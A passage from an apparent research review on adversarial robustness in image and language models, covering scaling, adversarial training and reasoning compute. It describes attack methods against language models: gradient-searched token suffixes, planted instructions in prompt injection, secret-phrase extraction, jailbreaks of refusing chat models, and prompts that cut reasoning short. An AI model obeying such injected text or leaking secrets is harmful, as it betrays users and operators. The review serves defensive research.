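The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. For example, one image of a horse no longer looked like one. The other 61% were too unclear to recognise.

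| Images counted | Record network | Network's correct answers plus people's on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images thus narrows the gap to 100%, but leaves the network 17 points behind people.

The human accuracy figure is rough because it comes from three labellers on the research team, a small and unusual sample. They scored only about a quarter higher on the unaltered versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of those too. Perhaps a third of their errors on the attacked images would have happened without an attack. The attacks also targeted this network, and attacks on a more robust one might produce more or fewer invalid images. The match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau could therefore be partly a coincidence. The 727 images are still good evidence that 100% accuracy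 is the wrong target on this test.

### Progress since 2024

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has hardly moved. The 98 robust networks in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison all date from 2018 to 2024. *MeanSparse* adds a step to networks that are already trained, but this step did not raise the CIFAR-10 record when it was retested. On ImageNet, the same step raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12% without a larger network or more data.

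The billion-parameter network that Wang, Li and colleagues trained beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. Its training set, model size and training schedule all differed from those of earlier networks, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

Better attacks can lower these figures. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that chooses its target classes differently from AutoAttack. It fooled every robust network in the comparison more often than AutoAttack did, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

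### Larger models without adversarial training

Most large image models are trained without adversarial examples. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, most of them trained this way, on datasets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They applied six kinds of changes to the test images: random perturbations, two types of geometric mask laid over the picture, added objects, corruptions such as noise and blur, and changes of style such as drawings. They set no perturbation budget, and most of the changes are easy to see.

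Across the 36 models, the average attack success rate followed two fitted lines:

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}), \qquad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

According to the paper's summary, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowers it by 13.4%. The formulas show that these are percentage points, not relative changes. For instance, going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the predicted success rate from 34.1% to 20.7%, a relative fall of 39%. Lowering it by the same amount with more data, from 36.3% to 22.9%, takes an increase from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

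Larger models usually have larger training sets, so each line also captures some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by 0.46 points and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.53. Data may still matter more than this suggests, because the 36 models also differed in design, training method and image quality, which a formula with two variables can't fully account for. Among CLIP models with the same design, those with more training data almost always did better.

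### Why curated data can beat more data

The largest version of DINOv2, trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close but were trained on about 155 times as many images. Many CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to poor images and captions collected from the web.

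More data from the same source doesn't necessarily weaken a shortcut. If 95% of the cows in a collection stand on grass, a collection ten times as large has more cows on beaches, but 95% of its cows still stand on grass. Grass predicts "cow" as well as before, so training still rewards relying on it. Choosing more varied pictures can weaken the link between cows and grass without making the collection larger.

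Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the quality of generated images affects how much adding more of them helps. With images from their worst generator, additional computation was best used mainly to enlarge the network, whereas with better images the dataset should grow almost as fast as the network.

Curation can also strengthen a shortcut. Westerhoff and colleagues found that selecting pictures with a CLIP model made the resulting model easier to mislead with written words. Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 also learns without captions, so its low success rate can't be attributed to curation alone.

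### Corruptions and optimised changes

Zimmerli and colleagues tested every model with the same changes, such as masks and blurs, so their results measure resistance to changes that were not tailored to a model's weaknesses. They leave gradient attacks to future work.

A model can become much more robust to such changes and still fail against an attacker. The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.02 shows how. If heavy noise randomly moves every pixel value up or down by 64 of the 255 brightness steps, the score typically moves by 0.28. When the correct class leads by 0.5, this noise causes an error about 4% of the time. If a better model with weights of the same size raises the lead to 1.5, the noise almost never causes an error. But an attacker who chooses the direction of each change can move the score by 1.93 with only eight steps per value, enough to overcome either lead.

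Large datasets also contain many blurred photographs, drawings and snowy scenes, so these become less unusual to a model as its training set grows. But ordinary datasets contain almost no images altered specifically to fool that model. *Beyond Accuracy* found that nearly all image models without adversarial training score below 10% under AutoAttack. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP, despite its large training set, assigns as large a region of image space to gibberish as to a bedroom.

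Running AutoAttack on the same 36 models at the usual perturbation budget might reveal little, because most would probably score close to zero whatever their size. It would be more useful to measure the smallest change that fools each model, which would show whether attackers have to alter a picture more to fool larger models.

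## Whether scale helps language models

Many language models belong to families whose members differ mainly in size, so researchers can run the same attack on every member and compare the results. These comparisons can address whether larger models are more robust without any special training, whether they gain more from adversarial training, and whether extra computation helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

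In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied all three. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text. They replaced each model's last layer with one that chooses between two labels, which left the models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

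In six classification tasks, the models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether a typed password matched the stored one, and which of two words was longer. Each model first trained on 20,000 ordinary examples. Even the smallest then labelled at least 98% of emails correctly, so the spam results mostly reflect robustness rather than basic ability.

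All three attacks added tokens to a text without changing the rest. The first tried up to 1,280 random strings of ten tokens. The second, GCG, used a gradient-guided search to choose ten tokens for each text. The third, BEAST, built a string of 25 tokens piece by piece without gradients. A spam email with a few stray words at the end is still spam, and the researchers checked samples of the attacked texts by hand. They calculated the attack success rate only from texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

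### Size without adversarial training

Larger Pythia models were more robust on average, but not consistently. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference.

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models did better at judging which conversation was more harmless, but not at detecting spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because much of Qwen2.5's training text came from larger models. Training on that text may have made the small models about as robust as the large ones on easy tasks.

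Chance also has a large effect. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an early account of the Pythia experiments, reports runs that started from slightly different versions of the same model, all saved in the last 3% of its original training. Changing the version or random seed could affect the attack success rate more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase did. Comparing two models with one training run each therefore gives weak evidence about the effect of size.

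Even where increasing model size helped, it was an inefficient defence. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), one of the researchers says that the attack success rate on spam fell from around 90% to 10%, but only with a roughly thousandfold increase in parameters.

Size helped most clearly in a test of Qwen2.5's chat models, where an attack counted as successful if the model answered a harmful request it had previously refused. Each larger model was harder to attack than the one before. These models had safety training, though, so the result doesn't show what size does by itself.

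### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the gradient attack. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

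Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked texts, to become as robust as smaller ones. But each round took so much more computation that the larger models needed more in total. If people have to write the attacks by hand, the number of examples may be the main constraint, and then a larger model has a clear advantage. If a program can generate as many attacks as the developer wants, computation matters more.

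With adversarial training, models of all sizes improved at similar rates. Where large models started out more robust, they kept their lead, but it didn't widen.

Large models did have an advantage when the added tokens appeared in a different position from training. The researchers trained models on texts with the tokens at the end, then tested them with the tokens 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the start. Like the reading model that Jia and Liang retrained, these models may have learned partly to ignore the end of the text.

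Results were less consistent when models faced a different method of attack from the one used in training. Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against BEAST. Training against random tokens lowered the gradient attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* had reported an earlier version of this test on smaller models, in which only the larger ones benefited. It is therefore unclear whether size helps a model resist an unfamiliar method of attack.

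### Attack cost against defence cost

Extra computation helped attackers much more predictably than extra parameters helped defenders. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If $a$ is 1, ten times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten and raises the success rate to 53%. If $a$ is 0.5, it raises the rate only to 26%. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, even after the researchers accounted for the extra computation each attack step takes on a larger model.

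How much scale helps also depends on the type of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the resources needed for a resource-intensive attack by about 20, but those needed for a lightweight attack by only 2.8.

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation used for adversarial training (horizontal axis) against the computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one text (vertical axis). Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the computation used for adversarial training also doubles the computation an attacker needs.

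Every curve had a slope below 1, so when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice as much. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much computation to double the amount the attacker needs. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides keep doubling their computation.

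But defenders can also switch to a larger model. The curves for larger models lay further up and to the left on the plot, so an attack took more compute for the same defence compute, and defenders needed less training to make an attack equally hard. If this shift continues as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending, even though each curve still has a slope below 1. Howe and colleagues therefore think that defenders could win in the long run, though they did not observe this crossover at any size they tested.

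### How fast the cost of defence grows

Canale tried to put a number on this shift using data that Howe and colleagues had published. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registered the method and the decision rule before looking at the results. The analysis covers eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each, Canale estimated how much computation the defender needed, including the search for attacked texts, to bring the success rate of a 128-step gradient attack down to 10% or less. The fitted formula is

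$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $B$ is the computation needed and $N$ the number of parameters. On spam, $\alpha$ was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about $10^{0.60}\approx 4$ times as much computation to defend, or between 2.6 and 6 times as much across the interval. The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Defence cost for a model ten times as large |
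|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |
| Password match | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |

The original training of a Pythia model takes computation in proportion to its size, so defending a larger model takes a smaller share of its original training computation. On spam, that share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed for defence fell by about 60% for each tenfold increase in model size.

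The exponent also helps explain why the curves shift. The computation needed for each step of the gradient attack grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, so a 128-step attack takes about ten times as much on a model ten times as large. If defence needs only four times as much, the balance shifts in the defender's favour by a factor of about 2.5.

That is slow progress if the defender starts far behind. Gleave said in 2024 that defence took orders of magnitude more resources than attack. If the gap is a factor of 100, and each tenfold increase in model size narrows it by a factor of 2.5, closing it would take a model 100,000 times as large. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker has to compute an attack for each text. An attacker can reduce that work by finding one phrase that works on many texts, as Wallace and colleagues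 did, or by computing the attack on a smaller model and hoping that it transfers.

The exponent of 0.60 has serious limits as a guide to current models. Pythia dates from 2023, the largest classifier in the analysis has 2.6 billion parameters, and sorting emails is much simpler than the work of a modern assistant. The training method also varied with size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest had five, and the attacks became stronger more gradually for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but they give an estimate of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too uncertain to help.

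The exponent also applies to only one method of defence. When the models were trained against random tokens instead, the gradient attack's success rate did not fall to 10% for any of them, so Canale could not estimate how the training needed grows with model size. There was also a hint, short of statistical significance, that it grows faster among larger models, in which case extrapolating from these sizes would underestimate it.

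### Cues in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models rely more on a particular cue, which tests of robustness to strings of stray tokens don't reveal. They used prompts with four solved examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". They added a neutral word or sentence, such as "movie" or "This is a shortcut.", to every example with one of the labels, then added the same cue to new texts whose correct label was the other one. A model that had linked the cue with the first label would get these wrong.

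GPT-2's larger version lost 34 percentage points on average when the cue was a word, and the smaller one lost only one. But the smaller version was close to guessing even without the cue, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The four models in the OPT family provide a better comparison. These are averages over four datasets and both kinds of cue:

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Loss with misleading cue | Accuracy with misleading cue |
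|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 19.2 points | 64.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 18.2 points | 64.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 19.5 points | 67.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 25.9 points | 64.1% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The averages support this only weakly, because accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in the three smaller models. The largest model's accuracy fell more, but it started higher and ended up about the same as the others'. The trend also didn't hold on product reviews with the sentence as the cue, where the largest model's accuracy fell the least.

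A model that learns well from examples should also be good at detecting a planted cue, because the examples are its main source of information about the task. If every positive review in the prompt ends with the same odd sentence, the user could want the model to recognise that sentence as part of the pattern. The models in the experiment had also received little or no training to follow instructions, unlike current assistants.

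*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* reports that larger Llama 2 chat models were less accurate on HANS pairs with word overlap but no entailment when the prompt included three solved examples from an ordinary inference dataset. Accuracy was 75.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 48.5% for the 13-billion model and 3.6% for the 70-billion model, which answered "entailment" almost every time.

But without the solved examples, the three models scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%, so size made almost no difference. The collapse depended on the prompt as well as on size. The more capable GPT-4 scored 99.3% with solved examples and 100% without, so better models can overcome this cue. Other cues still misled GPT-4. With solved examples in the prompt, adding a true but irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered its accuracy from 83.9% to 49.7%.

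### When size reduces reliance on a cue

A larger model may rely less on a cue if it gets better at recognising the real feature. In the two-feature example, where the answer followed the cue, suppose a larger model can read the real feature well enough for it to be right 99% of the time instead of 90%. The log-odds become

$$2.94\,c + 4.60\,r,$$

and the answer now follows the real feature. The model still uses the cue, which lowers its confidence to 84% when the two disagree, but no longer makes it give the wrong answer. If the larger model doesn't get better at reading the real feature, or gets better at reading the cue as well, size may not help. This could explain why results differ so much from cue to cue.

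*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested how models continue written reasoning that has been altered. Larger models coped much better with arithmetic errors, but size helped only a little when steps were missing. It hardly mattered when superfluous steps were added, because even small models ignored them. An average over all kinds of alteration would therefore hide where size helps.

Results are also mixed for cues in documents that a model looks up. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five kinds of irrelevant feature, including a document's format and metadata. Robustness generally rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, but at 72 billion it fell for three of the five kinds.

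Size also doesn't reliably protect models from misleading cues in the data used for further training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on instruction-following data that contained misleading correlations. At the higher of two levels of correlation, one training method gave accuracies of 33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. Another gave 35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2%, and a third gave 45.0%, 33.0% and 41.6%. Changing the training method affected accuracy at least as much as using a model more than 20 times as large.

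Language models can also use a user's opinion as a cue. In a separate experiment, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to stop agreeing with a view that a fictional person stated before a question. The computation needed grew as model size to the power 0.89, or nearly eightfold for a model ten times as large. The estimate was too uncertain to show whether this correction takes relatively less computation as models grow, as the defence of the Pythia classifiers did.

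Some of the best evidence that size can reduce reliance on shortcuts comes from vision-language models. *To See or To Please* (2026) measures how often a model takes a language shortcut, which means answering a question about a picture without properly using the picture. The rate was 27.5% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 4.7% for the version with 72 billion. But the larger model more often detected a problem with the picture and still gave the answer a user would expect (40.1%, up from 25.5%). Accuracy on ordinary questions barely reflected either change, rising only from 72.1% to 73.5%.

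Qwen3-VL, the next generation, showed both faults less often with only 8 billion parameters. It took language shortcuts 3.4% of the time and gave the expected answer despite a problem with the picture 3.9% of the time. When the picture was replaced with a blank one, it declined to answer in 92.7% of cases, compared with 55.2% for the older model with 72 billion parameters. *To See or To Please* attributes the improvement to changes in the later stages of training, though the two generations may differ in other ways.

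## Whether more computation at answer time helps

A developer can spend more computation on each answer instead of building a larger model. With a reasoning model, the developer or user can often do this by letting the model write out more steps before it replies. Longer reasoning might help the model detect a misleading cue and give it less weight.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model had to multiply 66 by 53. A passage before the question contained 22 attempts to make the model answer 42, and the model had instructions to ignore that passage. In its reasoning, the model first considered answering 42. It then went back to the instructions, split the multiplication into four parts and got the correct answer, 3,498.

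### What reasoning has to work with

Reasoning starts from what the model has already taken in. A language model can go back to any word of a problem while it reasons, but a vision-language model usually has only the numbers that its image encoder produced from the picture. Let $z$ stand for those numbers and $c$ for a possible class. However long the model reasons, its expected accuracy can't exceed

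$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c} P(c\mid z)\Big],$$

which is the accuracy of always choosing the likeliest class given $z$.

Better reasoning can raise both a model's overall accuracy and an attack's success rate. Suppose an encoder gives the same output for ten pictures, seven of swimmers and three of birds that an attacker has altered. A model that answers "swimmer" 70% of the time and "bird" 30% of the time gets $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3 = 58\%$ right. A model that reasons well always picks the likelier answer, "swimmer", and gets 70% right, but it gets the altered birds wrong every time instead of 70% of the time.

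Real encoders produce thousands of numbers, so an altered picture of a bird and a real picture of a swimmer will rarely give identical output. Some evidence of the bird may remain, and the language model may or may not be able to use it. It often can when the misleading cue is visible, as the largest LLaVA model did with sticky notes. Tiny pixel changes are probably harder to overcome, because attackers often compute them to make the encoder's output resemble its output for another picture.

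### Arithmetic with a passage to ignore

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, at several levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what the attacks would be. The models had to add or multiply two numbers, or solve problems from the MATH dataset. The attacker controlled a passage that the models were supposed to ignore, and tried to make them answer with the correct answer plus one, seven times the correct answer, or 42.

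One attack filled the passage with examples that ended in the kind of answer the attacker wanted. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. Reasoning also helped against an automated attacker, a language model that wrote a passage, learned how the target had responded and tried again, up to 25 times.

When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think this happened because a model with very little reasoning couldn't fully follow the attacker's pattern. With much more reasoning, the success rate fell towards zero here too.

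The hardest attack to resist replaced words with artificial embeddings, which need not match any real word, and used gradients to optimise them. Ordinary users of a commercial model can't carry out this attack. More reasoning helped models resist it on nearly all tasks, but with enough artificial embeddings it was still quite effective at the highest reasoning effort tested. The models did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's answer was easy to produce.

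The instructions in all these tests marked the misleading passage, which made one part of the job easy. In the distractor tests, the models had to work out which facts mattered, and reasoning models still lost accuracy. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern how well a model applies a clear rule to unfamiliar input, not whether it can tell which parts of its input to trust.

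### Reasoning that is too short or too long

An attacker can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that does this and combined it with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour. The combination worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview. The company running a model can watch for such attacks, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

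At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the longest reasoning than on answers of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the models were stuck in unproductive loops. But a difficult input can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm. A higher effort setting can therefore help on average even if the longest answers at that setting are the least reliable.

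### Smaller models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, looked for the same benefit in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing, using limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software ends the reasoning and adds "Final Answer:" when a model reaches its limit, and adds "Wait," to extend the reasoning if the model would otherwise stop early.

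In one test, each model received a task and a text with an unrelated instruction planted in it. The prompt told the model not to follow any such instruction. QwQ-32B, the clearest case, ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. In another test, users tried to get models to reveal a secret phrase. QwQ-32B kept it secret about 60% of the time, rising to about 80% with more reasoning.

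These figures count only the final answers. When Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning for signs that the attack had worked, the trend reversed. On the test with planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's score fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

They explain this with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of containing what the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

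$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reversal partly results from how failures are counted, because checking a longer text can only add failures. Suppose a model carries out the planted instruction in its reasoning, then identifies the mistake and leaves the result out of its answer. It fails if the reasoning counts and passes if only the answer does. Wu and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs a wrong final answer gains little from a mistake that the model corrects. But if users can read the reasoning, a secret phrase written there has already leaked. Models that use tools while they reason pose a similar risk, because an action can take effect before the model corrects itself.

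### What remains on attacked pictures

Reasoning helped much less with altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-accepting version of o1 on Attack-Bard, a collection of pictures altered by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard. The changes also mislead other models. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested, even though the prompts asked the model to concentrate on robustness.

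Every wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, even if the model would have mislabeled the picture without an attack. But ordinary mistakes can't explain all of the 39%, because the model was far more accurate on the unaltered pictures.

McDonald and colleagues tested whether the problem lay in how models represent attacked images by splitting the task between two models. A vision-language model described each picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label using only the description. LLaVA 1.5 described an attacked picture of an American coot, a black waterbird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however much it reasoned. Across the collection, more reasoning did not improve Claude's labels when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions of attacked pictures.

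An adversarially trained model described the same picture as a black bird, possibly a duck. Given this description, Claude wrongly answered "redshank" with little reasoning but correctly answered "American coot" with more. Extra reasoning can therefore help when the description keeps enough of the right evidence. The problem is probably less severe in ordinary vision-language models than in this experiment, because an encoder's full output keeps much more of the image than a short description does.

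### Reasoning combined with adversarial training

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation at answer time adds more robustness when the components of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Adversarial training makes attacked pictures more familiar, so models that have had it should benefit more from reasoning.

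The researchers tested this on Attack-Bard by asking models either to answer at once or to describe their thinking first. FARE-LLaVA has an encoder adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA, which comes from *Double Visual Defense*, had more extensive adversarial training at 8/255. The other three models had no such training. The table gives accuracy without and then with reasoning:

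| Model | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so accuracies can't be compared between the two groups. The gains from reasoning still follow the predicted pattern. Attacks reduced them by 4.5 to 6 percentage points in each of the three models without adversarial training, but not in either of the two models with it.

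On attacked pictures, LLaVA 1.5 gained 6.5 points and the adversarially trained Delta2-LLaVA gained 11. McDonald and colleagues stress that only the adversarially trained models improved by a statistically significant amount, but the collection has only 200 pictures, so the difference between these two gains amounts to nine pictures and could easily be due to chance.

Delta2-LLaVA's result may also have a simple explanation, which is that adversarial training defends the model and reasoning adds its usual benefit. Without reasoning, the model was equally accurate on attacked and unaltered pictures, so the attack had almost no overall effect on it. Reasoning then helped about as much as it does on any picture.

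A cleaner comparison used one reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, with and without light adversarial training of its image encoder. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved accuracy on attacked pictures only when the encoder had received this training. For one picture of a weevil, the trained version's reasoning included 28 mentions of the insect's distinctive snout. The original version's reasoning included four mentions of a snout but concluded that there wasn't one, and its answer was wrong.

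But the benefit did not always grow with robustness. Versions trained with a budget of 4/255 started out more accurate on attacked pictures than those trained with larger budgets, yet gained less from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both large and small gains from reasoning in a robust model would be consistent with it.

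They also ran white-box attacks meant to make models misname an object's shape, colour or texture. Here they increased computation by adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the right answer, such as one describing a round ball, and told the model to trust the text if the picture disagreed. At a perturbation budget of 64/255, repeating the sentence five times raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA 1.5.

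This is weak evidence about reasoning, because telling a model the answer is very different from letting it work the answer out. The perturbation budget is also very large. The attacks that fooled Delta2-LLaVA into answering "cube" made the ball look more like a cube, so a person might have started to see one too.

### When more reasoning favours the attacker

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues tested the newer commercial models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on pictures altered to resemble other pictures, at five levels of reasoning effort. More effort did not consistently lower the attack's success rate for either model. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, and the average similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

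The image encoder may explain this. If GPT-5.5's encoder responds to an altered picture much as the attackers' open encoders do, the model starts with evidence that mostly points to the wrong scene. A quick answer might mix the two scenes or stay vague. With more reasoning, the model might settle on the wrong scene because more of the evidence supports it, as in the example of the swimmers and birds. In one case from Nie and colleagues, the attack failed when GPT-5.5 answered directly but succeeded at high effort.

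Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.5's encoder, so this remains a guess. The scoring method could also contribute, because more reasoning may produce descriptions with more details to match. The six-point rise is also small enough that chance could easily produce it if the test used only 100 pictures. The evidence that reasoning fails to protect these models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms them.

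Researchers could locate the fault in an open model by fitting a simple classifier to the encoder's output for altered pictures and checking whether it can still identify the original scene. If it can, better reasoning might recover the right answer. If it can't, the model would need new evidence, for example from cropping or filtering the picture and encoding it again. This could work, because a median filter made the similar attack by Jia and colleagues less successful.

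### Simple questions, answered every time

Reasoning also helps less with vision on unaltered pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture's foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

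The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. With four tries and credit for any success, they reached 100%. But when a model had to get every variant in a family right on every try, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

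Some drop is inevitable, because four tries at each of four prompts give a model 16 chances to fail. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model with 96% to 98% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only 52% to 72% of families. The actual scores are higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. These models therefore have weak spots that someone crafting an input could look for.

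Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. Extra reasoning improved results much less on visual prompts than on text and symbolic ones, as one would expect if the encoder often misses a detail that the answer depends on. But LLaVA-OneVision's mistakes with five-legged animals suggest that the encoder isn't always the cause.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question for the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. They chose the questions in May and June 2026, before some of the models they later tested came out, and did not optimise the prompts against each model. The exam therefore does not measure robust accuracy. Someone who searched for one particular model's weaknesses could probably lower that model's score much further.
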